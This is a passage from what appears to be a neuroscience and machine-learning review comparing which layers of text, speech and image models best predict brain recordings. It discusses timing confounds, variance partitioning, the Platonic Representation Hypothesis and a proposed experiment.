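This is a serious problem for the claim that larger text models are more like the brain, but I think it is weaker evidence that training adds nothing in large models. Subtracting the untrained model's correlation from the trained model's measures what training adds only if the trained model still predicts everything the untrained one did. If training replaces information about timing with information about meaning, the two models could score the same while predicting different parts of the brain's response. A regression on both models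 together would show whether they do.

There is also evidence that high dimension alone is not enough for a model to predict brain activity well. In the story recordings, predictions from the random features that Cheng and colleagues tested levelled off well below those from the trained models. For image networks, Canatar and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 improved its predictions of inferior temporal cortex because its features matched the brain responses better. This held whether they used the trained or the untrained copy's spread.

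Of the four depths Lin and colleagues tested, the layer a quarter of the way up was generally the most predictive. This is somewhat earlier than the peaks Cheng and colleagues found for Pythia, at .33 to .50 of the model's depth. The comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues tested so few depths and included reading times in their data.

### Word position, timing and the choice of stimuli

An untrained text model can predict brain activity because its activations still depend on the current and preceding words, and so contain some information about the reader's position in the text. Lin and colleagues report that Feghhi and colleagues (2024) attributed most of untrained GPT-2 XL's predictive power to the position and length of each sentence. Lin and colleagues largely confirmed this on the same reading dataset, where sentence position and length predicted brain activity about as well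 as several of the smallest untrained Pythia models did. Larger untrained models predicted it better, so position and length are not the whole explanation.

Timing causes a related problem. Binhuraib and colleagues found that splitting neighbouring scans between the training and test sets inflates the scores. For the story recordings, Lin and colleagues kept scans together in 30-second chunks. This helps, but each chunk holds only 15 scans. Those at the edges of a test chunk may still have close neighbours in the training set, so it is safer to hold out whole stories for testing.

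If timing raised every layer's score by the same amount, the best layer would stay where it was. The trouble starts when some layers carry more information about timing than others. In this invented example, for simplicity, the two contributions add up:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the content of the story | .16 | .22 | **.25** | .23 |
| Extra score from timing | .10 | .05 | .01 | .01 |
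| Measured score | .26 | **.27** | .26 | .24 |

The best-predicting layer moves from layer 3 to layer 2. Antonello and colleagues discovered a drift at the start of a scan that helped speech models and the early layers of text models most. An artefact like that could create a gap between modalities or hide one.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe an experiment in which text models still predicted activity in language regions after the researchers controlled for information about individual words and for accuracy at predicting the next word. The smaller trained Pythia models also kept an advantage over their untrained copies. It is unclear whether these controls change which layer predicts best.

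The choice of stimuli can also make two modalities look more or less alike. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how much image models agree about each picture. Selecting pictures by this measure changes how closely image models match text models. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about the same pair of models if one used plain photographs of single objects and the other used cluttered or ambiguous scenes.

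### Two models that predict the same activity

If a text model and a speech model both predict a region, do they predict the same part of its activity? Variance partitioning answers this by fitting three regressions, one on each model and one on both together. It uses the share of variance explained, which is roughly the square of the encoding score. Suppose that the text model alone explains .15, the speech model alone .12, and both together .20. Then

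only text: .20 − .12 = .08

only speech: .20 − .15 = .05

common to both: .15 + .12 − .20 = .07

The common part is the variance that either model could explain without the other. Here it is almost half of what the text model explains.

A unique share for speech does not prove that the speech model encodes information that the text model lacks. Suppose a brain region responds to one property, and two models each contain a noisy copy of it, with as much noise as signal. Each model explains .50 of the region's activity. Because the noise differs between the copies, combining them cancels some of it, and together they explain .67. By the formulas above, each model then has a unique share of .17, although both encode the same property.

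Unique shares can be negative on new data, because the joint regression does worse than the better single model when the second set of features mostly adds noise. This happened in primary visual cortex when d'Ascoli and colleagues added text and sound to video.

The common share has a different weakness in that it does not show what the models have in common. It could mostly reflect word length, which affects both spelling and sound.

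Changing the metric does not remove this difficulty, though it can avoid another. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) used RSA to compare ten models with fMRI responses to 180 concepts. They chose it because a fitted regression makes it hard to tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the fitting. However, as noted earlier, RSA scores also depend on information in a layer that the brain region does not use.

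Two layers with the same encoding score can also fail in different ways. Canatar and colleagues write the prediction error as

E = R · √D

where R is the overall size of the errors along the separate directions and D is the number of directions over which they spread. An error of .4 could mean one badly predicted direction (R = .4, D = 1) or sixteen slightly wrong ones (R = .1, D = 16). Among the image networks they tested, layers with similar errors had a range of values for R and D. The single number that most studies report hides this.

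*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether encoding models and CKA can identify the correct model of a system. It replaced brain recordings with activations from artificial networks whose design was known. Success varied considerably and depended on the pictures as well as the networks. The task is harder with a real brain, because none of the candidate models is correct.

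### Do all modalities converge?

Some researchers hold that modality matters less as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that pictures and sentences reflect the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent that world in the same way.

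To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a text model represented most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, from 0 to 1, and chance is about .01. Better text models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only .16, which means the lists had on average fewer than two of their ten items in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

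The mathematical argument in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about an event. The paper acknowledges that this assumption often fails, since a photograph cannot easily express a belief in free speech. In those cases, it predicts that models will align only up to the amount of information the two kinds of data share.

They also suggest that networks are becoming more like brains, because both have to extract the structure of the same world. They rely on earlier studies for this and present no new brain recordings. Two models that are both similar to the brain also need not be similar to each other. If each model's predictions correlate at .5 with a voxel's activity, the correlation between the two models' predictions can be anything from −.5 to 1.

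López-Cardona and colleagues used the hypothesis to make predictions about brain alignment, for example that it should be higher for larger models and for models trained on more tasks. They judge that the 25 studies they reviewed support the hypothesis overall. I would trust the evidence on model size least, because most of the studies that found a benefit from size did not compare large models with untrained copies.

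Two re-tests in 2026 narrowed the original claim about models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, started from the bias mentioned earlier, that unrelated models can score above zero on measures such as CKA. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers makes it worse, because deeper models offer more pairs. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the score each time. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

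(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the original score s is below the threshold. A score of .30 becomes .26 if the threshold is .05, but only .07 if it is .25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and text models. The correlation between CKA scores and the text model's capability fell from .86 to .45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near .85. They conclude that the models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in their overall arrangement. The same correction would be a good check on Shen and colleagues' CKA scores, which were higher for text models than for image models.

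Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours extends beyond broad categories, because among 1,024 pictures the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When they compared one image model with one text model on larger collections, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from .135 with 1,024 items to .008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same modality still had an overlap between .35 and .62 in the large collections. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement between image and text stayed stable as the collection grew.

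A score of .008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, so the two models do share something. They seem to have the same broad categories but to arrange the items within each category differently. Koepke and colleagues think this also explains the other re-test, because comparing ten neighbours among 1,024 items, or about 1%, is already coarse. They found the same pattern between text and sound and between text and video, in collections of up to 100,000 items. More capable text models matched the audio model no better than weaker ones did, possibly because the sound captions were so short.

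The metric affects the conclusion here too. Koepke and colleagues compared image and text models using photographs with detailed captions. Agreement between the image and text models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between two image models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with RSA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues more generally that studies of convergence contradict each other because they use different criteria for counting two models as alike.

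These results provide little evidence about which layer best predicts brain activity. The study by Huh and colleagues and both re-tests use the best-matching layers, regardless of depth. Even if text and speech models converged completely, a text model could reach the shared representation halfway through its layers and a speech model near the end.

### An experiment that could answer the question

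To find out whether the best layer depends on modality, researchers could record brain activity in the same people while they watch films with speech, watch other films without sound, and listen to stories. The text models would receive transcripts and detailed descriptions, the audio models the soundtrack, and the video models the frames. The stories would give a text model and a speech model the same words, so neither would have an advantage in content.

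The models should come in matched sets, like the text and video pairs proposed earlier but with audio models added. Each modality needs several models that vary in size and random starting weights, because with only two or three speech models, one unusual network can produce the whole effect.

Researchers would divide the recordings into three parts, keeping each story or film whole. They would fit the regressions on one part, choose the best layer on another, and report its score on the third. Each layer's regression would also include the timing of the scan, the word rate, other low-level features and the activations of an untrained copy of the model. Researchers would then compare layers by the variance that each trained layer explains beyond these other predictors.

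The position of the peak needs its own error bars. One way to get them is to resample people and stories with replacement a thousand times and find each model's best layer in every sample. The gap between the speech and text peaks should be calculated within each sample. If the average gap were .32 but the middle 95% of the samples ran from −.05 to .60, the data would not show that speech models peak later. When a profile is flat, listing all the layers that tie for best is more accurate than naming one.

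The analysis by region would then separate the main explanations. For a given model and brain region, the relative depth of the peak could be written as

depth = average + modality + region + objective + size + (modality × region)

where each term is an amount added to or subtracted from the average. If only region mattered, text and speech models would peak at the same depth in each area. If modality had a uniform effect, speech models would peak later by the same amount everywhere. The last term allows the gap to differ between areas. A gap that appeared in the language network but not in auditory cortex would fit the idea that speech models need extra layers to turn sound into words. Researchers should repeat the analysis with plain layer numbers, and with Whisper's decoder both included and left out, since these choices alone can change the gap.

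Two checks would show how far to trust the answer. The first is to refit everything on half of the recordings and see whether the best layers change, as Canatar and colleagues' theory suggests they might. The second is a version of the known-network test. Researchers could build artificial voxels from layer 6 of a 12-layer network that is not among the candidates, add the delay and noise of a real scan, and run the whole analysis, then repeat the process with layer 9. If the candidate models' best layers were the same both times, the experiment could not have detected a shift of that size in a real brain either.
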